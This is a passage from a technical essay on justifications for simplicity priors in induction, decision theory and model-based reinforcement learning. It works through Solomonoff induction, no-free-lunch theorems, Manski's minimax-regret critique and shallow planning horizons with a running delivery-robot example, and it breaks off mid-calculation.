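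Sterkenburg accepts that these guarantees have to be weighed against other aims. The strongest possible guarantee would come from a set with a single hypothesis, which would leave nothing to learn. Even the best hypothesis in a small set may be bad, and modern machine learning mostly uses sets that are far too rich for the basic argument to apply.

The 2026 version therefore applies to rich sets of hypotheses and justifies complexity penalties, which machine learning calls regularisation. The learner arranges its hypotheses in a sequence of sets with increasing VC dimension and gives each set a weight. It then picks the hypothesis with the lowest total of error on the examples plus a penalty. The penalty is larger for sets with a high VC dimension or a low weight. Sterkenburg argues that the learner must trade fit for simplicity in this way to get even a weaker form of the guarantees for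 a rich set. The guarantees hold even if the truth is complex. On this view, preferring simple models is a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false.

The strategy is clever because it can gain a lot and lose only a little. Suppose there are 100 nested sets with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, all with equal weight. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the formulas give these margins of error, up to a constant factor:

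| VC dimension of the smallest set with the best hypothesis | Margin with the penalty | Margin when fitting the largest set without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.101 |
| 25 | 0.057 | 0.101 |
| 50 | 0.076 | 0.101 |
| 100 | 0.104 | 0.101 |

The penalty greatly improves the guarantee if the best hypothesis is in one of the early sets, and worsens it by about 2% if that hypothesis is in the last set. A high error on the examples, or a choice from one of the last sets, is a sign that the learner should start again with different sets.

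One objection is that all this depends on the sets the learner starts with. The philosopher John Norton thinks that appeals to simplicity in induction merely stand in for background facts. On his view, fitting simple curves first works only if the order of the curves matches the processes that produced the data. In 2022, Falco Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues found that the penalty has a better bound than plain fitting if the truth is in the simple set, but a worse one if it is in the complex set.

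Sterkenburg replies that a learner who doubts its ordering is still wise to use it, because it loses little if the ordering is wrong. The argument is sound, but it applies equally to any ordering. A learner that put timetables full of odd exceptions in its early sets would get the same table of margins. The argument therefore gives a reason to have some order of preference and to let the data overrule it, but the order itself has to come from knowledge of the environment.

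Sterkenburg proves that fitting without a penalty cannot provide the guarantees for a set with an infinite VC dimension, but he acknowledges that he has no proof that every other method must trade fit for simplicity. The theory also assumes that the examples are independent and that their distribution stays the same.

### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, published in 1964, does not need independent examples. An agent sees a sequence of digits, such as the record of open and shut days, and gives a probability for each digit before seeing it. The theory assumes that some computer program gives the true probability of each digit from the digits before it. Solomonoff's predictor is an average over all such sources. It gives a source whose shortest program has K bits a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. (The best-known version, which Leonid Levin made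 rigorous, instead feeds random coin tosses to a universal computer.)

Because the average includes the true source with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, the probability it gives to any sequence is at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability the true source gives it. Suppose a predictor's loss on each outcome is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to that outcome. Then over any sequence, however long, the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor is at most K bits more than the true source's. Sterkenburg proves this bound in *Solomonoff Induction* for averages over any list of predictors, with −log₂ of the true source's weight in place of K.

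A bound on squared error follows. Let qₜ be the true probability that the door is open on day t and pₜ the predictor's probability. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the expected extra charge on day t is at least (2/ln 2) times (pₜ − qₜ)². Adding up the days gives

E[(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + …] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K ≈ 0.35 K.

If the door has the same chance of being open every day and a 20-bit program describes this, the predictor's total squared error is at most 6.9, even over infinitely many days, so its errors must approach zero.

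The server in the basement runs a 100-bit program that determines every outcome, so the true source has zero log loss and Solomonoff's predictor has a total log loss of at most 100 bits. Each time the predictor gives a probability of ½ or less to what happens, it loses at least one bit. This can happen on at most 100 days, and on all the others it predicts the door correctly. The bound does not account for the 2⁶⁰ steps that the robot would need for each prediction.

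No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. The proof goes back to a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose the robot had a program for such a predictor. An engineer could copy it into the door's controller and each night set the door to whichever state the program gave a probability of at most 50%. The resulting record is computable, since the controller computes it, but the robot's predictions never converge on it. Levin's version can't be computed either. A computer can approximate its underlying weights from below, but a prediction is a ratio of two such weights, so the robot can't tell how close its current estimate is. Any version that stops after a fixed time is no longer guaranteed to learn every computable source.

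Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory owes its success to Occam's razor. The proof works because every source has some positive weight. An average that gave the server's program a weight of ½ and the steady door 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would have the same kind of bound, with a better constant for the server and a worse one for the steady door. Kelly makes a similar complaint about proofs that a simplicity prior eventually leads to the truth, since almost any prior does. He says crediting the simplicity bias is like saying that a flat tyre helps you get to work because you can fix it. Solomonoff's bound is stronger than a proof of eventual success, because it limits the total error. But it gives a reason to favour short programs only if the agent cares most about doing well when the source's program is short.

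### Kelly's argument from changes of mind

The arguments so far are about prediction, while Kelly asks whether simplicity helps to find the true theory. These questions differ because even a law of the true form can overfit if a scientist estimates its many parameters from a few measurements.

In Kelly's example, a detector registers particles at irregular intervals. A scientist has to settle on the right total eventually, knowing that it is finite but not when the last particle will arrive. A scientist who follows Occam's razor never assumes more particles than have appeared, and so changes their mind at most once for each particle.

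Suppose two particles have appeared, and a rival says that the total is three. If no more particles appear for long enough, the rival must go back to "two", because otherwise they would never reach the truth if the total were two. A third particle can then appear and force them to say "three" again. Since first saying "three", the rival has retracted two claims, while the scientist who followed the razor has retracted one. Every further particle can force at least one more retraction from each of them, so the rival never makes up the difference.

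This argument doesn't assume that the total is likely to be small, or depend on the language used to describe the theories. The more complex theories here are the ones a scientist may have to adopt after later observations. For example, the detector can show that there are at least three particles, but never that there are no more than three. Kelly thinks the same structure exists in other problems, such as choosing the degree of a polynomial or finding causal links, but not in inferring an arbitrary computable function, so his argument does not support Solomonoff's prior.

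The argument covers only the worst case. If the third particle arrives straight after the rival's announcement, the rival has retracted nothing and the follower of the razor has retracted "two". The argument also puts no limit on how long a scientist may hold a false theory. Retractions set an agent back if it has to rebuild something each time it changes its theory, but the delivery robot can change its model without losing anything. It loses reward on the days when it takes the wrong corridor, so a robot that changes its model once, after a year of failed deliveries, does worse than one that changes its model three times in the first week.

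### No free lunch

A simplicity prior can't improve prediction in every environment, because that would contradict the no-free-lunch theorems. In one of these theorems, a learner sees the yes-or-no answers for some of a finite number of cases and predicts the rest. If every possible assignment of answers to cases is equally likely, every learner gets exactly half of the unseen cases right on average.

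The proof works by counting assignments. Whatever the learner has seen, each possible pattern of answers for the unseen cases belongs to exactly one remaining assignment, so these patterns are still equally likely. After four open days from Monday to Thursday, one remaining timetable has the door open on Friday and one has it shut, so a robot is right in half of these worlds whichever it predicts. Another version of the theorem doesn't use an average. If there are infinitely many possible cases, then for any learner, no fixed number of examples is enough to reach a given accuracy for every assignment and every distribution of cases.

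This is consistent with the Occam bound, which applies only when a short rule fits the answers. Random answers practically never fit one. There are at most 2²⁰ rules of up to 20 bits, and each matches 1,000 random answers with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the probability that any of them matches is at most 2⁻⁹⁸⁰.

Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, and later Micah Goldblum and colleagues, reply that the theorem uses the wrong average because it weights all assignments equally. Almost all assignments are patternless, like almost all possible records of the door, so equal weighting amounts to near certainty that the world has no patterns, whereas the problems people want to solve do have them. Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree that much practical data has compressible structure, and they attribute the success of neural networks largely to a bias towards simple functions, which suits such data. For them,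 the open question is why the data we care about is so simple.

The theorem itself supports part of this reply. All learners do equally well in patternless worlds, so these worlds give no reason to reject a preference for simplicity. Suppose an agent gives patternless worlds a weight of 99.9% and worlds with some structure 0.1%. If one learner gets 90% of unseen cases right in the structured worlds and another gets 60%, their overall averages are 50.04% and 50.01%. The gap is tiny, but it comes entirely from the structured worlds, so only they determine which learner is better. A little evidence of structure would also sharply reduce the 99.9% weight. Once a 20-bit rule has fitted 1,000 days, even an agent that had given structured worlds one chance in a billion should be almost sure that it lives in one.

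(This applies to counts of right and wrong answers. An agent that pays for overconfidence, as it does under the logarithmic charge, can lose by seeing patterns in a random world.)

The reply doesn't show that the structure will be simple in the agent's own language, rather than in one with words like "shopen". Ordinary compression programs shorten many kinds of data, which is evidence that the structure is often simple in the agent's language. This evidence comes from the environment, and none of the theorems could have supplied it.

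A simplicity prior therefore does best in environments like the building with the Wednesday cleaners, where the pattern has a short description in terms the robot already uses and doesn't change after the robot learns it. It has no advantage over other priors if the door is random. It does harm if a short rule fits the log but fails on new days, for example because the robot has kept records only in term time and the cleaners work differently in the holidays. The engineer who copies the robot's program can defeat any prior the robot can compute.

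## Why better prediction need not mean better decisions

The guarantees for simple hypotheses limit how often a predictor is wrong, or by how much. They don't account for how much each mistake harms the agent. Statistical decision theory, which the mathematician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, does account for this harm. It gives agents a reason to act as if they had a prior, but much less reason to choose one that favors simplicity.

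### States, rules and risk

A decision problem consists of a set of actions, a set of states of the world the agent considers possible, and a loss for each action in each state. A decision rule assigns an action to each possible set of data. The data depend partly on chance, so the loss does too. A rule's risk in a given state is its average loss in that state.

Suppose the delivery robot sees five days of the door's log and must then settle on a corridor. It considers only two states, one in which the door is open at random on 80% of days and one in which it is open at random on 30%. Let the loss be the negative of the reward, so a low risk means a high average reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, five possible rules perform as follows.

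| Rule | Average reward if open on 80% of days | Average reward if open on 30% of days | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go north | 0.472 | 0.177 | 0.172 |
| Always go south | 0.349 | 0.349 | 0.124 |
| Go north after three or more open days | 0.465 | 0.321 | 0.028 |
| Go north after four or more open days | 0.440 | 0.343 | 0.033 |
| Go north after two or fewer open days | 0.356 | 0.205 | 0.144 |

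One rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. The last rule in the table, which goes north exactly when the log looks bad, is dominated by the three-day rule. The first four rules are all admissible, so the robot needs another criterion to choose between them.

The robot can choose a rule by three main criteria. It can minimise its expected loss under a prior. If it gives the two states equal weight, it picks the three-day rule, with an expected reward of 0.393. It can minimise its worst-case loss by always going south, which guarantees 0.349. Or it can minimise its worst-case regret, which again leads to the three-day rule. Leonard Savage suggested this last criterion, minimax regret, in 1951 because he thought that looking only at the worst states was too pessimistic (Dominitz and Manski,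 2025, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*). The table supports his objection, since a robot that minimises its worst-case loss ignores the log completely.

### The complete class theorem

Wald's complete class theorem applies when there are finitely many states, the agent may choose between rules at random, and the set of achievable risks is bounded below and includes its lower boundary. The conditions on risk hold when there are finitely many actions and possible data sets. Under the theorem, every admissible rule minimises expected loss under some prior, and every inadmissible rule has an admissible one that dominates it. Conversely, a rule that minimises expected loss under a prior is admissible if the prior gives every state some weight.

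With two states, the first part of the proof can be drawn on a graph. Each rule is a point, with its risk in one state on the horizontal axis and its risk in the other on the vertical axis. Choosing between two rules at random, with varying odds, gives every point on the line between them, so the achievable points form a convex set. If a rule is admissible, no achievable point lies below and to the left of it. A straight line through the rule's point then separates the achievable set from that lower-left region, and this line cannot slope upwards. Its equation is w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ = c, where r₁ and r₂ are the risks and neither w₁ nor w₂ is negative. Rescaled to add up to 1, w₁ and w₂ form a prior, and the rule minimises w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, the expected loss under that prior.

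The theorem does not hold as stated when there are infinitely many states. Suppose the mean of a bell curve could be any number, and a statistician estimates it by averaging the measurements. This rule is admissible for squared error, but no prior whose weights add up to 1 makes it optimal. It is only a limit of rules that are optimal for wider and wider priors.

Many people take the theorem as a reason to be a Bayesian, but it gives no reason to favour simplicity. A robot that gives the 80% door a weight of 0.5 uses the three-day rule, and one that gives it a weight of 0.2 uses the four-day rule. At a weight of 0.001 the robot goes south even after five open days, and at 0.999 it goes north even after five shut ones. All of these rules are admissible, and so are the rules from a prior that favours long, convoluted hypotheses, as long as it gives every state some weight. Admissibility excludes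 only blunders like the last rule in the table.

### Manski's challenge

If the robot waited, a longer log would soon show whether the door is open on 80% of days or on 30%. Economists call a question an identification problem if no amount of further data of the same kind would answer it. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) is about these problems.

Suppose a health planner knows that treatment A succeeds with probability 0.6. In the trial of treatment B, 80% of the patients dropped out before the clinic recorded their outcomes, and half of the others recovered, so the recorded successes make up 10% of all patients. B's probability of success is 0.1 if none of the missing patients recovered and 0.9 if they all did. A trial ten times as large with the same dropout rate would leave this range just as wide.

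Suppose the planner considers only the two extremes, and that "patients stay away once they are well" is the simpler hypothesis in the planner's language. If the planner selects the simpler hypothesis, everybody gets B. If that hypothesis is wrong, B succeeds with probability 0.1 and A would have succeeded with probability 0.6, so the regret is 0.5. The planner doesn't account for this risk, because B dominates A under the only hypothesis the planner kept. Dominitz and Manski make the general point that an agent considering too few states will dismiss good actions as dominated.

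Manski objects that nobody has shown why choosing a hypothesis for its simplicity should lead to good decisions, and as far as he knows, philosophers of science have not addressed the question. His main example is the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1953 that the choice between hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well must be partly arbitrary, and recommended simplicity as one consideration. Friedman never explained why a scientist has to choose one hypothesis instead of reporting what each predicts.

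The razor also doesn't clearly favour one hypothesis. Statisticians often assume that data are missing at random, which here means that the missing patients did as well as the others. Under that assumption, B succeeds with probability 0.5, so the planner should use A. Dominitz and Manski remark that the assumption is very simple, which gives it a surface appeal under Occam's razor. A planner could therefore use the razor to defend either treatment.

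Manski would have the planner keep all the hypotheses and apply a decision criterion to the whole set. If a share q of the patients gets B, the overall success rate is 0.6 + 0.3q under the simpler hypothesis and 0.6 − 0.5q under the other. The regret is 0.3(1 − q) under the first and 0.5q under the second. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at q = 0.375.

| How the planner decides | Share of patients who get B | Success rate if the simpler hypothesis is true | Success rate if the other is true | Worst regret |
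|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select the simpler hypothesis | 100% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Minimise worst-case loss | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Minimise worst-case regret | 37.5% | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.1875 |

The minimax-regret split stays the same if the planner considers every success rate between 0.1 and 0.9, because the largest regrets occur at the two ends. If all patients must get the same treatment, minimax regret chooses A, because its largest possible regret is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the other treatment. Manski and two colleagues have applied the criterion to climate policy, where several dozen groups run models and nobody has found a reliable way to identify the best model.

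Sometimes a modest assumption settles a decision without ruling out all but one hypothesis. In another of Manski's examples, three clinicians' records limit the survival rate under a treatment to 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If the three groups of patients would respond alike, the rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. A planner could then choose another treatment with a known rate of 0.6 without learning the first treatment's exact rate. But the three groups may not respond alike, and Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" is that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible.

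### Weights in place of a selection

An obvious reply is that an agent with a simplicity prior can average over the hypotheses, as the robot did, instead of selecting one. If the simpler hypothesis has weight w, the expected success rate of B is

0.9w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.8w,

which is greater than 0.6 only if w is greater than 0.625. Suppose the other hypothesis takes one more bit to write down. The weights are then 2 to 1, so w = 0.667, B has an expected success rate of 0.633, and the planner chooses B. With equal weights B would have 0.5, and the planner would choose A.

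The planner with the 2-to-1 prior makes the same choice here as one that selects the simpler hypothesis, but their choices could differ if A were more likely to succeed. If A succeeded with probability 0.7, the threshold for w would rise to 0.75, and the averaging planner would switch to A while the selecting planner would still give everybody B.

I think this reply answers the complaint about selection, but not the question of where the weights come from. In the corridor, a poor prior set the robot back a week or two, because the data in the log soon corrected it. But the two hypotheses about the missing patients give the same probability to everything the clinic can record, so the weights stay at 2 to 1 however much data it collects. Every patient's treatment therefore depends on a one-bit difference in description length. In a language that made the other hypothesis shorter by one bit,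 w would be 0.333, B would have an expected success rate of 0.367, and every patient would get A.

Arguments from learning theory do not help with this. The Occam bound, for instance, limits a rule's error on new cases like the recorded ones, but the two hypotheses disagree only about patients without a record. Dominitz and Manski similarly object that Bayesian treatments of missing data require a prior even though there is often little credible basis for one. They extend the objection to artificial intelligence, where Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in 2007 defined an agent's intelligence as its average performance over all computable environments, with more weight for simpler ones. Dominitz and Manski point out that this is expected welfare under a particular prior, and say they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simple environments are more likely.

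But minimax regret also has a weakness, because its answer depends on which hypotheses are listed, however far-fetched some of them are. Suppose the robot has found the door open on 1,000 days in a row, and its list includes every possible sequence of open and shut days. "Always open" and "open for 1,000 days, then shut" both fit the log. If the door is open tomorrow, going south has a regret of 0.59 − 0.35 = 0.24. If it is shut, going north has a regret of 0.35. The robot minimises its worst regret by going north with probability 0.41. With this list of hypotheses, it would use the same probability on its first day, and no log, however long, would change it.

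Dominitz and Manski use "nihilist" for someone who considers so many states possible that credible information goes to waste. To avoid this, they want the set of states to be realistic, but they admit that "realistic" is as vague as the words it replaces. In a discussion of Goodman's "grue", Manski says that a scientist who assumes that physical properties are stable may reasonably expect green things to stay green. I think this assumption acts as a prior. It rules out "open for 1,000 days, then shut" before the calculation starts, and giving that possibility a small weight would have had much the same effect.

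Much of Manski's challenge therefore holds, but it applies more narrowly than his attack on Occam's razor suggests. When the data can never separate the hypotheses, simplicity gives a planner no good reason to stake patients' lives on one of them, and a 2-to-1 weighting based only on description length is hardly better justified. But an agent still has to prefer some hypotheses to others to learn from data that can eventually separate them, and that preference has to come from outside the data.

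### What an agent gains from an order of preference

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and Larry Samuelson proved a result of this kind in *Preferring Simplicity* (2009). They introduce it with two commuters who check every twelve hours whether a bus is running and record 0 1 0 1 0 1. Sally picks the simplest theory that fits, that the bus runs in every second period. Lisa, who cares only about fit, picks the theory that the record follows the binary digits of 43/128, which begin 0101011 and continue with zeros, so she expects one more bus and then none. Both theories fit perfectly, so Lisa has no reason to prefer Sally's. She also has no reason to prefer her own to the digits of 42/128, which also fit but predict that the bus never runs again.

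In the formal model, an agent predicts a 0 or a 1 in every period, earns 1 for each correct prediction, and wants the highest long-run average earnings. A theory is a function from past observations to the next one. The agent has a countable list of theories, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The list includes the true theory, and every finite record of observations fits at least one theory on the list.

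An agent guided by fit alone earns ½ on average. For any record, some of the theories that fit it perfectly predict that a 0 comes next, and others predict a 1. The proof assumes that the agent is equally likely to pick from either group, so the agent is right half the time, whichever digit comes next.

Now suppose the agent ranks theories in a fixed order, with only finitely many at or above any given theory, and always uses the highest-ranked theory that fits its observations so far. Each rival ranked above the truth either makes the same predictions as the truth forever, which does no harm, or eventually makes a wrong prediction and is ruled out. There are finitely many such rivals, so from some day on the agent makes no more mistakes, and its long-run average is 1.

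Without the condition on the order, an agent can do worse than by tossing a coin. Suppose it ranks theories that predict a 1 in the first period above those that predict a 0, then breaks ties the same way using the second period, the third, and so on. If the bus never runs, infinitely many theories rank above the truth, so the agent predicts a bus every time and earns 0. Keeping a theory that has worked so far is not enough either, unless the agent also has some chance of choosing the true theory whenever it looks for a new one.

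Ordering theories by program length in bits meets the condition, since there are only finitely many programs of any length. But so does any numbering of the theories, including one that puts a million absurd theories first. Accordingly, in the second version of the work, *Subjectivity in Inductive Inference*, Gilboa and Samuelson (2011) no longer call the order simplicity. They call it subjective, meaning only that it doesn't depend on the data, and mention simplicity as one possible source.

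### A random world

If the world is partly random, the preference for simplicity has to override fit. Suppose each observation has a 10% chance of departing from the true theory's prediction. After 1,000 periods the true theory will have made about 100 errors, while some other theory on the list will have matched all 1,000 observations by chance. An agent that insists on the best fit will therefore reject the true theory and keep switching between theories that have matched the data only by luck.

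In Gilboa and Samuelson's solution, the agent accepts any theory that has been right at least a share γ of the time, with γ slightly below 1 − ε, and uses the one it ranks highest among those. This is not quite sufficient. They construct a set of highly ranked theories in which whichever one the agent is using predicts wrongly, and its success rate recovers while the agent uses another. With ε = 10% and γ = 80%, eighteen such theories are enough, by their formula, to keep the agent's success rate down to 10%.

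The agent can fix this by requiring a theory's record to have stayed above the threshold over a long stretch of periods, not just now. As the threshold approaches 1 − ε and the agent waits longer before it starts judging records, its average approaches 1 − ε, the best possible. The agent doesn't need to know ε in advance. If it keeps changing theories, the threshold is too high, and the agent can lower it until its choices settle down.

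Gilboa and Samuelson's defence of picking a single theory is compatible with Manski because their agent has different payoffs. It earns its reward by predicting observations that it then sees, so two theories that agree on all future data are worth the same to it. The two hypotheses about treatment B agree on all the data the clinic will ever have, but patients do much better if one is true than if the other is. If the clinic ranks the wrong hypothesis first, its data will never correct that ranking.

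A long-run average also doesn't show how long the learning takes. In the example of the server in the basement, with its 100-bit program, an agent that tries theories in order of length may have to reject almost 2¹⁰⁰ shorter programs first, and in the worst case it makes a wrong prediction for each one. Solomonoff's predictor, which averages over all programs, is wrong on at most 100 days. Both have a long-run average of 1. Gilboa and Samuelson still favour picking one theory because it demands less of the agent. A scientist can use the simplest theory that fits without having thought of all the others or given them numerical weights. They show that the preference for simplicity also helps an agent that discounts the future, if the agent is patient enough, though how patient it must be depends on the world it is in. We can infer little from this about small samples, where a simple but false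 model can do better than the true one.

The theory also assumes that the agent's list includes the true model. In case it doesn't, the agent can guess at random whenever its average falls noticeably below ½. It then does no worse in the long run than an agent guided by fit alone, even in a world designed to fool it.

### Priors as degrees of concern

So far, a prior has represented how likely each state is. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that if all possible worlds exist, a prior might instead represent how much the agent cares about what happens in each of them.

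The arithmetic allows this because weights enter a decision only as multipliers. The expected value of an action a is

w₁u(a, 1) + w₂u(a, 2) + …,

where u(a, s) is how good the outcome of a is in world s. If we double the weight of a world and halve all its utilities, nothing changes. An agent that thinks simple worlds are twice as likely and an agent that cares about them twice as much will therefore make the same choices.

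Evidence affects degrees of concern the same way it affects prior probabilities. A policy says what the robot will do after each possible log, and its instruction for a given log matters only in worlds that produce that log. So when the robot decides what to do after the log it has seen, it weights each world by its concern for that world times the probability that the world produces that log. Bayes' rule uses the same product, with prior probability in place of concern.

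Dai leaned towards this reading because priors are arbitrary. Even Solomonoff's prior depends on a choice of universal computer, and the agent cannot have learned from observation which one to choose. This arbitrariness is a serious flaw in a belief but may be less of one in a value, since an agent can care about whatever it likes.

On this view, both worlds contain patients, and a planner with weights of 2 to 1 cares twice as much about those in the simple world. The weights are not a guess about the missing patients. Giving B to everybody scores 2 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.9, and giving A scores 2 × 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8, so the planner chooses B. If B then fails nine times out of ten, the planner has learned that these patients live in the world it cares less about, but it has not made a mistake.

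If a simplicity prior measured how much an agent cared about each world, serving the agent's goals would mean doing well on a sum over all worlds, weighted by that concern. The prior would always serve an agent that had one, because it would be part of the agent's goals. The only questions left would be whether the agent does care more about simple worlds and whether its policy maximizes the weighted sum. How well it did in the world around it would be one term of that sum.

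Treating a prior as a measure of how much an agent cares about each possible world removes most grounds for criticising the prior. A robot that walks into the same shut door every morning could care almost exclusively about worlds in which the door opens the next day. It is also hard to see why a patient should matter less because the laws of her world take one more bit to write down, as a simplicity prior would imply on this view.

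An agent's concerns may also differ from its builder's. The robot's builder wants parcels delivered in one particular building. If the robot spends its days outside a shut door there, the builder gets nothing from the robot's success in simpler worlds. For the builder, the robot's weights are a guess about that door, and its regret in that building measures how much a bad guess has hurt its performance.

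## Planning from little experience

A robot in a new building has to act before it has much data, so its model will contain errors. Planning makes their effect worse because the robot looks for the plan with the highest predicted value, and a plan can rank highest either because it is good or because the model overestimates its value.

Suppose the robot has tried ten unfamiliar routes twice each, and each route works on half of all days. The probability that at least one route worked both times is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. If the robot uses the share of successes as its estimate, it then picks a route with an estimated success rate of 100%. Its ten estimates are right on average, but it acts only on the highest. If it also had an old route that works on 80% of days, it would abandon that route in 94% of cases and then lose an average of 0.3 deliveries a day. Longer plans make this worse, because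 with two possible actions at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 sequences to compare.

### From model error to lost value

The simulation lemma, which goes back to the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, limits the damage. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and R_max. Let ε_R be the model's largest error about the reward for any action in any state. Let ε_T be its largest error about transitions, where the error for one action in one state is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and modelled probabilities of each next state. Then for every policy, the value in the model differs from the value in the environment by at most

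(1/(1 − γ)) × (ε_R + γ ε_T R_max / (2(1 − γ))).

To see why, suppose the agent's calculation uses the model for a single step and the true environment after that. The reward for that step is wrong by at most ε_R. The model also puts up to ε_T/2 of the probability on the wrong next states, and the values of two states can differ by at most R_max/(1 − γ). This gives the second bracket. The full calculation uses the model at every step, so these errors add up over a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ) steps.

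The model may underestimate the value of the best policy by up to this amount and overestimate the value of the chosen policy by as much, so the agent loses at most twice the bound. Suppose R_max is 1, the model has the rewards right, and it assigns one thousandth of the probability to the wrong next states, so that ε_T = 0.002. With γ = 0.9, the agent loses at most 0.18 out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.99, it loses at most 19.8 out of 100. Making the horizon ten times as long raises the possible loss from about 2% to about 20% of the total.

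### Planning with a shorter horizon

An agent can therefore gain by planning less far ahead than its goal requires. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, separate two discount factors. One, γ_eval, belongs to the goal and measures how well the agent does. The other, γ, is a setting of the planner, which looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) steps. The agent knows the rewards, estimates the transitions from n samples of every action in every state, and follows the policy that is best in the estimated model. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss is at most

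R_max (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R_max / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / (2n)).

The loss is the agent's regret, measured with γ_eval from the starting state where it is largest. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. |Π| is the number of policies that would be optimal for γ under at least one possible set of transition probabilities, given the known rewards.

The first term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, and it grows as the horizon gets shorter. In the corridor example, a patient robot (γ_eval = 0.99) should go south when the door is open on 80% of days. If it planned with γ = 0.9, it would go north and lose 0.14, even with a perfect model.

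The second term is the loss caused by the model's errors. It shrinks with more data. It also shrinks with a shorter horizon, partly because fewer policies can then look optimal. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so if no two actions tie, a single policy is optimal whatever the transitions are. Raising γ never removes a policy from the set of those that can be optimal. If a policy is optimal for some γ in an imagined environment, we can add a fixed chance at every step that nothing moves, and with the right chance the same policy is optimal for a larger γ. As γ approaches 1, the set grows to at least |A|^(|S|−2) of the |A|^|S| policies, provided that some states offer better rewards than others. The size of this set, |Π|, has the same role here as the number of hypotheses in the Occam bound.

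Jiang and colleagues present this count as the new part of their result, but it has little effect on the bound in small problems. With ten states, two actions and δ = 0.05, raising |Π| from 1 to its maximum of 1,024 multiplies the second term by 1.4. Raising γ from 0 to 0.99 multiplies the factor 1/(1 − γ)² by 10,000. The bound is also very loose. With γ_eval = 0.99 and R_max = 1, no policy can lose more than 100, yet with 100,000 samples of every action in every state, the bound on the loss is 92 at γ = 0.9, 85 at γ = 0.965 and 165 at γ = 0.99. The bound correctly predicts that an intermediate horizon is best, but an engineer can't use it to choose one.

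The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions, and set γ_eval to 0.99. For each MDP they drew 1,000 data sets of each size (5, 10, 20 and 50 runs of ten random actions). Five runs give an average of 2.5 samples for each action in each state. They estimated a model from every data set, planned in it with values of γ from 0 to 0.99, and measured the loss in the true MDP. The loss was U-shaped in γ, as the theorem predicts. The best γ rose with the amount of data in almost all the MDPs, but its average stayed below 0.65 even with 50 runs.

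The same pattern appeared with a planner that had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of simulations. In RockSample, a standard test problem in which a rover looks for valuable rocks, an intermediate search depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated runs rose from 5,000 to 100,000. An agent can also choose γ from its own data. With three-fold cross-validation, it splits the data into three parts, plans with a model built from two of them and scores the policy in a model built from the third. This method performed nearly as well as the best fixed γ at every data size, though the scores are somewhat biased because they are calculated in a model built from little data.

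How much an agent loses by planning over a short horizon depends on the environment. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) identifies properties that limit this loss when the model is accurate. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) uses two of them in a new bound for estimated models: the largest difference in value between any two states, and how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state. If actions have no effect on later states, a planner that looks one step ahead loses nothing. One-step planning is therefore enough for a website that recommends products if today's recommendation doesn't affect how visitors respond to later ones.

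Lefebvre and Durand extend these measures to agents that can't observe the whole state, and argue that short horizons may suit them especially well. One reason is that such an agent acts on the average value of the states it might be in, and these averages differ less than the values of the states themselves. Suppose one state is worth 10 and another 0. If the agent is never more than 60% sure which one it is in, its expected values stay between 4 and 6, so it has less to gain by steering towards the better state.

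A single planning horizon for the whole environment is also wasteful if the model's accuracy varies from place to place. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that learns how quickly its model's errors build up around each state and plans further ahead where they build up slowly. The agent learned good policies from less experience than model-free agents and other model-based agents.

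### Ten floors and one shortcut

The agent can keep its detailed model and plan less far ahead, or it can use a less detailed model. Suppose the robot works on ten floors equally often. On each floor it can take the main corridor, which is worth 0.5, or a shortcut, which is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The shortcut succeeds with probability 0.7 on nine floors and 0.45 on the tenth. The best policy is to take the shortcut on those nine floors and the corridor on the tenth.

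The robot has tried the shortcut twice on every floor. A pooled model has one success rate for the whole building, and an unpooled model has a separate rate for each floor. The robot takes the shortcut on a floor only if the model's estimate for that floor is above 0.5.

With the pooled model there are two possible mistakes. If the robot takes the shortcut everywhere, it loses 0.05 on one floor in ten, or 0.005 on average. If it takes the corridor everywhere, it loses 0.2 on nine floors in ten, or 0.18. It makes the second mistake when at most ten of its 20 trials succeeded. The tenth floor contributes 0, 1 or 2 successes with probabilities 0.3025, 0.495 and 0.2025, and the 18 trials on the other floors must then contribute at most 10, 9 or 8. So the probability is

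0.3025 × 0.1407 + 0.495 × 0.0596 + 0.2025 × 0.0210 = 0.076,

and the expected loss is 0.076 × 0.18 + 0.924 × 0.005 = 0.018.

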